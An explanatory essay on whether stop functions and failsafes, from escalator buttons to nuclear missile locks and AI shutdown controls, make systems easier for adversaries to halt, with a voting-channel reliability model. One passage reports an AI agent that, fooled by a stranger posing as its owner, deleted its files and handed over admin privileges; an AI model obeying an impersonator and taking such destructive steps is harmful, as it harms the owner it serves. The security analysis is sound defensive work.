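# Failsafe mechanisms under attack: whether a system that authorities can shut down is easier for adversaries to shut down

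## What a failsafe is and how an adversary can use one

A failsafe is a mechanism that brings a system to a safer state, usually a stopped one, either on command or when it detects danger. Examples include the red button beside an escalator and the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Lawmakers have required failsafes since the nineteenth century. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law gives people the power to halt machines, cites an American statute of 1893 that made railroads fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

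American ballistic missiles show why an owner might prefer to do without a failsafe. On a test flight, a range safety officer can destroy a missile by radio if it goes astray, which is called command destruct. The physicist Frankel (1990) pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that missiles carrying nuclear warheads have no such mechanism, and they still have none. According to Allen and Levin (2024) in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, planners deliberately left it out because they feared that an enemy's radio signals could disable the weapons in flight. Deployed missiles lack a failsafe only after launch. Before launch, coded locks (permissive action links, or PALs) guard many American nuclear weapons, and according to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires software safeguards that make it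 far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

A device that is a sensible precaution on the test range can therefore be a weakness in war. People who build electricity meters, trains, computer chips and AI services now face a similar choice about whether to include a way to shut them down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governments may need the capacity to shut down dangerous AI systems fast. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for research on emergency responses that introduce no new vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether governments can have a fast shutdown capacity without introducing such vulnerabilities.

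The stop function, popularly called a "kill switch", is the part of a failsafe that halts, disables or destroys the system. The authority is whoever has the right to use it, which can be a commander, an operator, a regulator or sometimes the supplier. An adversary is anyone who gains by stopping the system, or keeping it running, against the authority's will. A hostile stop is one that an adversary causes. A failure to stop occurs when the system keeps running after the authority orders a stop. Engineers call it an automatic trip when a sensor or monitor sets off the stop without a human command.

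### What a system does when in doubt

Engineers also sort systems by how they behave when something breaks. A fail-safe system stops or enters some other harmless state. (The hyphenated "fail-safe" describes a behaviour, while a "failsafe" is a mechanism.) A fail-secure system stays locked. A fail-operational system keeps working, generally because it has spare parts. An airliner, for example, can keep flying when one engine fails because its engines are fuelled and controlled separately.

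Le Guernic (2014), in *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis*, explains the difference between fail-safe and fail-secure with an electromagnetic lock. A fail-safe lock opens when the power goes out, so people can leave the building. A fail-secure lock stays shut, so the secret papers behind it remain protected. A building should have both, with fail-safe locks on the office doors and fail-secure locks on the safes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in its glossary that a fail-safe system may still suffer a security compromise when it shuts down to prevent damage, and that a fail-secure system may still suffer damage while preventing a compromise.

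Safety and security can conflict. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) gives the example of a server outage in which the safety engineers want to log in remotely to repair a faulty setting, but the security response to the same outage shuts off remote access. Something similar happened to Facebook, whose engineers needed physical access to fix the fault.

Le Guernic notes that all of this vocabulary concerns faults. It does not cover active attack, which is a serious gap because an attacker picks the fault for its effect. A burglar can open a building's fail-safe doors, for example, by cutting the power. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which Perez consulted, a driver who ran over a warning detonator on the track had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. This is excellent practice when equipment breaks,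 but it also lets a saboteur hold the train just by preventing further signals.

Counting faults can mislead in the same way. To certify equipment for sensitive NATO data, analysts work out how many independent faults it would take for the data to leak. But an adversary can cause several related faults at once. For example, a stolen master key can defeat several safeguards together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

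### Four hostile routes

An adversary can exploit a failsafe by forging or stealing the authority's command, by making a hazard appear so that the automatic trip activates, by deceiving or coercing the authority into ordering the stop, or by blocking a stop that the authority needs.

An adversary can forge a shutdown command if the system can't check who sent it. This is how a prankster with a universal remote can switch off the television in a bar. Perez describes a more serious case, in which an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with real tools and accounts) shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The usual remedy is authentication, which requires proof, typically cryptographic, that a command comes from the authority. Authentication works well against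 guessing but much less well against theft, because a command made with a stolen key is indistinguishable from a real one. Frankel put the chance of guessing a properly designed destruct code at far below one in a million, but conceded that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage.

An adversary can trigger an automatic failsafe by feeding its sensor a false hazard, however well the owner protects the shutdown commands. For example, someone without a key can empty an office building by holding a lighter under a smoke detector. Weapons with some autonomy are open to similar attacks. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, whose software restricts what it may do without fresh human input when its data link drops or its navigation becomes unreliable. That caution is correct, but it also gives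 an opponent with a jammer a way to make the weapon hold back.

A pupil who phones in a bomb threat on the morning of an exam gets the head teacher to clear the school. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the order is genuine and comes from the right person. A credible threat can have the same effect as a lie. Misusing a train alarm can resemble either this kind of manipulation or forging an order, depending on where the train is. On current British carriages, as Perez describes them, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, so any passenger can in effect stop the train. Between stations the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform. Someone who wants to strand a train in a tunnel must therefore mislead the driver, which is harder than pulling a handle. Malicious pulls remain common. One operator, Greater Anglia, counted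 219 in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

An adversary's remaining option is to keep the failsafe from acting. A foreman trying to meet a quota does this when he tapes down the guard switch on a machine so that the machine keeps running with the guard open. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

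A defence against one route of attack can open another, so it matters which route an adversary is likely to take. Washington's transit authority once declined to publicise its escalator stop buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In February 2026, a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator at Davis station on the Boston subway for more than twenty minutes while passengers went by and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator caught a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but they suggest that making an escalator easy to stop helps save victims, even though it also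 helps pranksters. Requiring a password or second signature for a stop command involves the same trade-off, because it makes the command harder to forge but adds something that can be missing in an emergency.

### From limited to strong

A strong failsafe acts from a distance, quickly, on many units, and is hard to override. A limited failsafe has a restricted reach, speed, scope or duration, or has a switch that turns it off. Most real failsafes are strong in some respects and limited in others. The escalator button acts at once, but it stops only one escalator, has to be pressed by someone standing next to it, and works only until staff restart the machine.

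How much an adversary can gain probably depends most on the failsafe's scope. Frankel observed that a spy at a single missile field could compromise only a small fraction of the force, and that the risk grows as codes are held in fewer places higher up the chain of command. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, describes an extreme case in which a state secretly finds one flaw and uses it to compromise a very large number of chips at once. Sometimes the scope is wide because nobody built a narrower control. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that the company withdrew the models from everybody because it could not sort its users by nationality. NIST's *fail soft* entry describes a system with limited scope, which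 shuts off only the affected, non-essential functions and keeps the rest.

To press a shutdown button on a wall, an adversary has to go there in person and risk arrest. A shutdown command sent by radio or over a network removes the need to travel for both the authority and the adversary.

The balance is less clear for speed. An authority needs a fast stop when harm spreads fast. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes systems hard to shut down, puts rapid growth in a system's power first among the obstacles, because people may have all the access they need and still react too late. But if an adversary triggers a fast stop, nobody has time to notice the fraud and cancel the order. A sudden stop can also cause harm itself. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect immediately and can throw riders off their feet, whereas the "glide stop" used for ordinary halts slows the steps gently.

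Failsafes also differ in whether their effects can be reversed. A train can move off again after a false alarm, and Anthropic restored its public model to service worldwide nineteen days after the order. A missile's self-destruction is permanent, so the owner loses the whole weapon to a single successful forgery.

Finally, some stop functions can themselves be switched off. American military equipment often has a "battle short", a setting that bypasses protective shutdowns. A technicians' manual, *BATTLE SHORT MODE OF OPERATION*, describes one that keeps an overheating computer powered, which is usually necessary only in battle. The override can be partial. According to the technical manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, battle short on the generator for one military radar prevents a shutdown for low oil pressure or overheating, but an overload or a frequency fault still stops the machine. Frankel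 proposed something similar for missiles, a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once leaders had irrevocably decided on war. A stolen destruct code would then be worthless. However, the disabling function also becomes a target for anyone who wants the stop to fail.

### When stopping does harm

Where an owner should settle on this scale depends largely on what happens after the stop. A factory's metal press is safest when it is stopped. If a disgruntled worker hits the emergency button needlessly, the firm loses some production, and it can accept many such losses to save one worker's hand. A hospital's power supply endangers hardly anyone while it runs, but cutting it puts patients in operating theatres and on ventilators at risk within moments. A weapon that stops in battle leaves its crew exposed to the enemy. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers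 of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes the worst case, in which one state hacks another's nuclear command system, makes its weapons unusable, and uses the temporary monopoly to coerce it.

Some systems fall between the press and the hospital because people can stop them safely only in the right order. Perez explains that a running chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and that an abrupt halt can release them. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and cut its fuel and electrical power, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people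 died. No adversary was involved, but one who understood the brakes could have caused the same disaster using only the ordinary shutdown.

The harm from stopping a system can also grow after the system is designed. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that once other valuable things depend on a system, removing it damages them too, and the people who rely on them gain a reason to resist. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not suffice for AI. A stop function that was harmless when few people used a service may let an adversary do serious damage ten years later.

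This section is about outsiders who want to trigger or block a shutdown, whether or not the AI system would itself resist being switched off. Researchers study that separate question under the name corrigibility, which *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines as an AI's disposition to admit external correction.

### What the evidence can show

There are several kinds of evidence on hostile stops, and none can replace the others. Mathematical models show what follows if their assumptions hold, for instance that two keys are never stolen together, but adversaries work largely by breaking such assumptions. The record of nuclear weapons decisions shows what officials feared and what safety they gave up because of it, but not that the enemy could have done what they feared. Design studies like Frankel's show that a mechanism is feasible on paper, but not that it would work once built and operated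 by tired people.

Security tests are the best proof that a weakness exists, because somebody has actually stopped a real device or prevented it from stopping. Estimating how often this happens outside a laboratory requires incident records, which are skewed towards hostile stops because those are obvious when they happen. A blocked stop function may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and investigators discovered Triton only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez examined some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Because his collection covers only incidents that caused harm, it cannot show how often a stop came early enough to prevent any.

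Experiments on AI systems measure success rates under controlled conditions, which depend heavily on the models and tasks the experimenters chose. Disputes between buyers and suppliers show how much a customer will give up to avoid depending on someone else's off switch, although both sides have reasons to exaggerate because they are bargaining. Laws and company policies are the easiest evidence to collect but the furthest from practice. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure on high-risk AI systems, but Perez finds that it does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence.

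## What theory says about stopping on command and resisting false commands

A pipeline with two shutdown valves, one behind the other, shows why a system that is easier to stop might also be easier to stop wrongly. Closing either valve stops the flow, so adding the second valve makes it less likely that the flow continues in an emergency but more likely that it stops for no reason. Ye (2020) uses this example in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* to explain that a failsafe can go wrong by failing to act when there is a hazard or by acting when there is none. Engineers call the second kind of failure a spurious trip.

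Safety engineers have paid much more attention to failures to act than to spurious trips. Ye notes that IEC 61511, an international standard for safety equipment in process plants, requires designers to state how many spurious trips they will tolerate but gives no formula for calculating the number. A related standard, IEC 61508, classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because the plant stops. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* points out that a spurious trip can itself be dangerous, for example when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. "Safe" is also a poor description of a hostile stop, because stopping the system is the harm the adversary wants.

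### Voting among channels

Suppose an authority can send a stop command through n independent channels, such as three radio links with different keys, or three officers with a password each. Each channel has a probability p of failing to carry a true stop command. When an adversary attacks, each channel also has a probability q of being under the adversary's control and carrying a false stop command. The owner picks a voting rule, which sets how many channels must agree before the system stops.

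Under a 1-of-n rule, any single channel can stop the system. A true command fails only if every channel fails, which has probability pⁿ if each fails independently with probability p. An adversary needs just one channel, so if each is compromised independently with probability q, the probability of a hostile stop is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Under an n-of-n rule, all the channels must agree, so the probability of a failure to stop is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and the probability of a hostile stop is qⁿ.

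A 2-of-3 rule lies in between. A true command fails if exactly two channels fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. These add up to 3p² − 2p³. An adversary also needs at least two channels, so the probability of a hostile stop is 3q² − 2q³.

The table gives the results for p = 0.05 and q = 0.01. Its last two columns show how many channels an adversary must control to force a stop and how many it must block to prevent one.

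| Rule | Failure to stop | Hostile stop | Channels to force a stop | Channels to prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.000125 | 0.0297 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.143 | 0.000001 | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | 0.0003 | 2 | 2 |

Compared with a single channel, the 1-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules are each better at either stopping on command or resisting false commands and worse at the other, like the valves on the pipeline. The 2-of-3 rule is better at both. It fails to stop about a seventh as often as a single channel and allows about a thirtieth as many hostile stops. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable.

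However, 3q² − 2q³ is smaller than q only when q is below one half, and the same is true for p. If an adversary has a better than even chance of capturing any given channel, a 2-of-3 vote makes a hostile stop more likely than a single channel would.

The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a designer could build reliable machines from unreliable parts (Shannon, 1958). In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) showed that this is possible with enough relays in the right arrangement. A relay can fail to close when it should or close when it shouldn't, just as a stop channel can miss a real command or act on a false one.

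Part of the trade-off remains. Ye gives the general rule that if M of N channels must agree to stop a system, then N − M + 1 of them must behave properly to avoid a false stop. An adversary must therefore compromise M channels to force a stop and N − M + 1 to prevent one. These two numbers add up to N + 1, so with three channels they total four, and raising one lowers the other. More protection against both kinds of attack requires more channels. With five channels and a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of a failure to stop falls to about 0.0012 and the chance of a hostile stop to about 0.00001, but the extra channels require more equipment, staff and time.

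### Failures with a shared cause

All of these figures are for channels that fail independently, so they leave out common-cause failures such as a stolen master key. Engineers usually allow for these with the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975.

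The same model applies to takeovers. If a tenth of them capture every channel at once (β = 0.1), an attack has a 0.001 chance of capturing all the channels together and a 0.009 chance of capturing each one separately. Under the 2-of-3 rule, separate takeovers produce a hostile stop with a probability of about 0.00024, which brings the total to about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure. Under the 3-of-3 rule, the probability of a hostile stop rises much more, from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

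Rausand and Lundteigen observe that the term for common-cause failures is the same whatever the voting rule. Adding channels therefore stops helping at some point, and a hundred channels that depend on one master key are no safer than that key. The device that counts the votes is another shared weakness, because an adversary who captures it doesn't need any of the channels. Lyons and Vanderkulk, who studied triple redundancy in computers in 1962, set out to measure how much imperfect voting circuits reduce its benefits.

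Shared causes also block true commands. If a tenth of communication failures affect every channel at once, the probability of failing to stop the system rises from 0.000125 to about 0.005 under the 1-of-3 rule, and from 0.007 to about 0.011 under the 2-of-3 rule. The 2-of-3 rule is still better than a single channel at both stopping on command and resisting false commands, but by a smaller margin.

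A tenth is a realistic figure for industrial equipment. The checklist in IEC 61508 yields betas between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed betas of 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an earlier handbook. Of 279 dangerous hidden failures in shutdown valves, 68 were part of common-cause events. But the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns that uncertainties in its own models could sometimes exaggerate the potential for shared failures.

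Nobody has a comparable figure for adversaries. The oil and gas betas describe equipment that failed to act, and false stops may have different shared causes, which is why Lundteigen and Rausand doubt that the IEC 61508 checklist suits spurious trips. A jammed valve actuator, for example, explains why a valve doesn't close but not why it closes too early. Beta is probably higher for deliberate attacks than for corrosion or poor maintenance, because an adversary looks for the weakness that the channels share. If beta were 0.5, the 2-of-3 rule would allow hostile stops with a probability of about 0.005, only half that of a single channel.

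Owners can lower beta by making the channels less alike. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared software, staff, procedures and location among the factors that can make components fail together, and recommend separating components and using different designs. For stop commands, this could mean storing the keys in different buildings under different administrators. Some industries avoid varied equipment because it is more complicated and gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes.

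Stolen keys also differ from faulty sensors in how long they go unnoticed. In Ye's formulas, two independent faults cause a false stop under a 2-of-3 rule only if the second occurs before technicians repair the first. The first fault can occur in any of the three channels and the second in either of the other two, so if each channel has faults at rate λ and a repair takes time T, false stops occur at a rate of about 6λ²T. Ye assumes that such faults usually reveal themselves and that repairs often take less than 100 hours.

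A thief, by contrast, can steal one key and wait for a second. Suppose each key leaks once a century on average. If the owner detects and replaces a leaked key within 100 hours, an adversary will hold two at once about seven times in a million years. If leaks go unnoticed for five years, this will happen about three times in a thousand years, more than 400 times as often. Voting therefore protects much better when the owner changes the keys regularly, even with no sign of theft.

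### Whether to have a stop function at all

The error rates alone do not tell an owner what to build, because a failure to stop and a hostile stop can do very different amounts of damage. A simple rule compares what a stop function is expected to save in a year with what it is expected to cost:

value = a(1 − p)L_A − h q L_S

- a is how often per year the authority will really need to stop the system.
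- L_A is the loss that a successful stop averts.
- h is how many times per year an adversary will seriously try to cause a hostile stop.
- L_S is the loss from a hostile stop.
- p and q are now the error rates of the whole arrangement, including its voting rule.

In an example with invented figures, the authority needs to stop an owner's system once in a thousand years (a = 0.001), and doing so averts a loss of 10 billion dollars. An adversary tries to abuse the stop once in ten years (h = 0.1), and a hostile stop costs 5 billion. A perfect stop function would save 10 million dollars a year on average. A single channel saves 9.5 million and loses 5 million to hostile stops, for a net value of about +4.5 million. The 1-of-3 rule saves almost the full 10 million but loses nearly 15 million, for a net value of −4.9 million. The 2-of-3 rule has a net value of +9.8 million if the channels are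 independent, and about +9.3 million if a tenth of takeovers are shared.

The 1-of-3 rule is the most dependable way to stop this system, but the owner would be better off with no stop function at all. Owners who think only about emergencies could easily make the mistake of choosing this rule.

Sometimes every available design has a negative value. Suppose a hostile stop would cost 500 billion dollars instead of 5 billion, as it might if the system were part of a country's defences. With independent channels, the 2-of-3 rule then loses about 5 million dollars a year, while the 3-of-3 rule gains about 8.5 million. But if a tenth of takeovers are shared, hostile stops cost at least 50 million a year under any voting rule, and even a perfect stop function would save only 10 million. In that case the best choice is to have no stop function, unless the owner can reduce the shared risk. The planners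 who left command destruct out of nuclear missiles seem to have reasoned similarly, though not necessarily with numbers.

Nobody knows a or h with any precision, so the rule is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) say much the same about reliability calculations in general in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*. With the original figures, a single channel becomes worse than nothing if adversaries make more than about one attempt every five years. The 2-of-3 rule remains worthwhile up to about 1.6 attempts a year, even if a tenth of takeovers are shared. An owner who is very unsure about h therefore has a good reason to prefer the 2-of-3 rule.

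The rule also treats h as fixed, although adversaries choose their targets. If one command can stop a million devices, more people will try to steal it. But L_S should include only the extra harm the stop function makes possible. An enemy who can already bomb a power station gains less from being able to switch it off.

### The argument against special access

The best-known case against building in access for authorities comes from the debate over encryption. Police forces have asked for products that would let them read encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts argued against requiring such access in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Neumann (2015) set out their objections more briefly in a column of the same title.

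One objection is that companies would have to stop deleting each decryption key right after use, a good practice that prevents a thief from reading earlier or later messages. Another is complexity, because hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test new features, and testing would be difficult because police would normally use the features in secret. The group also feared that the stored keys would attract attackers. Security engineers would usually keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but both are impractical because the police want quick access. According to Neumann's column, Chinese agents hacked into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for counterintelligence.

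The point about earlier messages does not apply to stopping machines, because a thief who steals a stop key can only use it to halt machines from then on. Complexity is often a smaller problem too, because a stop function can be as simple as a switch that cuts the power, and its owner can test it openly. A hostile stop is also easy to notice, so the owner knows to change the key after it has been misused, whereas a thief could read messages for years without anyone noticing. Changing the key helps little, however, if its first misuse destroys a missile or halts a whole country's devices.

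Stored stop keys are just as dangerous as other stored keys, because a central store of them is just as tempting to attackers. They are also often needed more urgently. A detective may be able to wait a day for another key holder to answer the phone, but the operator of an overheating reactor can't. A 2-of-3 rule eases this problem because one of the three holders can be absent, but it doesn't remove it. Neumann also asks which governments should have access to a product that people use in many countries, a question that a supplier of machines with a remote stop must answer too.

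The Clipper chip, a famous example from the same debate, supports a different conclusion. The US government proposed it in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The chip sent a locked copy of each call's key along with the call, and two agencies each held a share of the key that would unlock it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only after checking the locked copy. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the check was so weak that users could find, by trial and error, a fake copy that passed it but was useless to the police.

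NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the techniques were too slow for ordinary phone calls, quoting an estimate of 28 minutes from Blaze's draft. It also quoted Blaze's admission in the draft that none of the methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. The flaw helped users escape the authority but did not let outsiders in. An equivalent flaw in a stop function could keep the authorities from stopping the system, but would not let adversaries stop it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) later described the growing database of users' keys as a more fundamental problem, because eavesdroppers would have wanted it. Clipper faded away, so there is no record of how well the agencies would have protected a large database of keys.

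Clipper shows that the people a control is meant to restrain may be the ones who defeat it. The voting model treats p as a matter of chance, like bad radio reception. But an owner who wants to keep a machine running can examine it for months and raise p to nearly one. A stop function meant for unwilling users has to withstand this kind of attack, while one that protects a willing owner, such as a factory's emergency button, does not.

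Together, these arguments are a strong reason not to keep the stop keys for many systems in one place, but a much weaker reason to leave out stop functions, especially local ones that need no central key.

### What authentication cannot fix

Authentication reduces the part of q that comes from forgery. Frankel's estimate for guessing a destruct code covers only that part, and an insider doesn't need to guess. Threshold control helps against a single disloyal employee, and security researchers have proposed shared control for the off switch in electricity meters. But threshold control does little good if the same administrator manages everyone's keys.

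Requiring several key holders to agree is also weak against deception and coercion. If three officers hold separate keys but see the same false radar picture, they will agree in good faith to stop the system. In the model, the false picture is a common cause. For the vote to protect against deception, the owner must give the officers independent evidence as well as independent keys. Blackmail is easier to resist if an adversary has to find and threaten several people, though a government can coerce all the key holders who live under its laws.

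An adversary can trigger a shutdown without using the command channels by creating a false hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish between a false signal, such as sunlight that sets off a flame detector, and a real one that isn't an emergency, such as a welder's flame. In their formula, the rate of spurious trips from such events is the rate of the events multiplied by the probability that the failsafe works, so a more reliable failsafe is also more likely to respond to a false hazard. Voting among three flame detectors helps if one is faulty, but not if an adversary lights a fire in front of all three. Requiring different kinds of evidence, such as smoke as well as heat, makes the deception harder but could delay the response to a real fire.

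An adversary may gain even from false stops that do little damage. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips destroy operators' trust in a safety system and may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Someone who wants a plant to keep running through a real emergency could start by triggering a series of false stops.

Even the protection against forgery depends on mathematics that may turn out to be weak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had been testing unreleased AI models and had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods chosen to withstand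 quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) calls this a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. Both companies nevertheless plan to move their systems to the newer methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The algorithms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings would help anyone forge a stop command. But a broken algorithm is a clear example of a common cause, because it exposes every channel that relies on it, however well each key holder guards their key. If an adversary had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the algorithm behind all three channels, a 2-of-3 rule would allow at least as many hostile stops as the single channel in the table.

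Using different algorithms on different channels would help, and so would making the algorithms replaceable, though an adversary who captures the update mechanism can install a new key. Newer algorithms are not always safer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack put no production system at risk.

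### Limiting the damage by physical design

An owner who can't be sure of keeping adversaries out can try to make a successful attack less harmful. Steffenson, a manager at Idaho National Laboratory, argues for this approach in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. Steffenson thinks defenders of power grids and water systems can no longer count on keeping up with attackers, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The laboratory promotes a method of identifying the functions that must not fail, working out exactly how they are delivered, and putting the most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach" without disconnecting everything.

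A mechanical relief valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control computer is doing, so an adversary can't disable it over a network. A pump might have a manual restart beside it, and a hospital might have a generator that no remote command can switch off. These measures do not prevent a hostile stop, but they make it shorter or less dangerous.

In the decision rule, they reduce L_S, the cost of a hostile stop, instead of q. Suppose the owner in the earlier example cut that cost from 5 billion dollars to 500 million. The value of a single channel would double from 4.5 million a year to 9 million, and the 1-of-3 rule would gain about 8.5 million a year instead of losing 4.9 million. The choice of voting rule and any error in estimating q would both matter much less. This is a considerable advantage when only a few organisations know which cryptographic algorithms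 have weaknesses.

The same limits can also hinder the authority. If the owner restricts each command to a tenth of the machines, and both L_A and L_S fall by nine-tenths, the value of a single channel falls from 4.5 million to 450,000. The restriction helps only if it reduces the harm from a hostile stop by more than it reduces the benefit of a legitimate one. That is likely when emergencies are local, such as a fire at one pumping station, because the authority rarely needs to stop every station at once but an adversary would like to. It is less likely when a hazard spreads through all the machines together, as a malicious software update might, because the authority then needs the ability to stop them all at once, which is also what makes the stop function dangerous.

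## Decisions about locks and destruct commands on nuclear weapons

Military organisations have argued about stop functions on nuclear weapons since the 1950s. They want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, which the journalist Eric Schlosser calls the "always/never" dilemma in an essay on Common Dreams (2014). The weapons must therefore resist both enemies who try to disable them and thieves or rogue officers who try to fire them. In the United States, only the president may order a nuclear strike. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 policy.

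In the 1950s, planners gave "always" far more weight. President Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order a reply. He secretly allowed about half a dozen senior commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own authority if their forces were under attack and there was no time to reach him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a network of sensors and computers that could let junior officials launch missiles if it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and nobody could reach the leadership. Both guard against an enemy who tries to disable a whole arsenal by killing the person who gives the order. They also increase the number of people who could start a war by mistake, and Eisenhower feared that someone might do "something foolish down the chain of command".

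Bombers allowed a compromise, in which commanders could get their aircraft off the ground early without committing themselves to war. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes "positive control", a 1958 procedure in which bombers took off on an alarm and waited at "failsafe" points for orders to attack or return. A crew that heard nothing turned back. A missile can't wait in the air, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) points out that nobody can call it back or give it a new target after launch.

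### Locks for the weapons in Europe

In December 1960, fifteen members of Congress toured NATO bases and found foreign soldiers guarding, moving and handling American nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, saw German pilots sitting in aircraft that carried American atomic bombs. The only thing preventing them from taking off was a single American sentry with a rifle.

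Agnew backed the permissive action link (PAL), a switch inside each weapon that interrupts the arming circuit until somebody enters the right code. An ally can therefore hold the bomb without being able to set it off. The Kennedy administration called for such locks on NATO's weapons in June 1962 and gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wanted the locks to restrain Americans as well as allies. A historical account reposted by OpEdNews lists an "individual psychotic" and premature use in a tense moment among the dangers the locks were meant to prevent.

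The armed services disliked the idea of permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They feared that an extra mechanical part would make the weapons less reliable, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Experience in Europe showed that they were partly wrong. In a crisis, commanders could disperse locked weapons to many bases with less worry about who might seize them, and an enemy would find the dispersed weapons harder to destroy. Each weapon then needed a code, but the force as a whole was more likely to survive an attack. The services eventually accepted PALs largely for this reason.

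Even so, installing PALs took a long time. In 1974, during an armed conflict between Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons.

### The fear of "dudding" the force

Kennedy's directive covered only the NATO arsenal. For years the Air Force and the Navy kept locks off the weapons they alone held. They argued that the code might not arrive from the White House in an emergency, and that Communist saboteurs could exploit the locks. Schlosser quotes "a top Air Force general" who objected to "the very existence of the lock capability" because "knowledgeable agents" could use it to "dud" the entire force of Minuteman missiles.

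Allen and Levin identify the general as Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. However, they apply his remark to a "recall or self-destruct mechanism". Their source is Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, but that phrase is their own paraphrase and comes before the quotation begins. In Schlosser's essay, the quotation includes "the lock capability", so Power was almost certainly talking about locks. The mix-up is understandable because, according to Schlosser's book, SAC kept command destruct off operational missiles out of a similar fear. Neither article identifies the document in which Power made his objection.

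Power's fear had some basis in how Minuteman worked. A committee under James Fletcher studied the missile's safety in 1961, and the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) describes about a thousand wires running from each launch centre into a network of fifty missiles. The committee recommended a "Launch Enable System" that would keep every missile disabled until it received an enabling order, separate from the launch command. An enemy who blocked or corrupted that order would keep the missiles in their silos.

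But an enemy who can cut off the enabling order can often cut off the launch order too, with or without a lock. The lock adds to the danger only if it gives the enemy something new to attack, such as a code that every missile shares. Power's phrase about the entire force suggests a weakness of this kind. Giving each squadron its own code would reduce it but make the launch order longer and more complicated.

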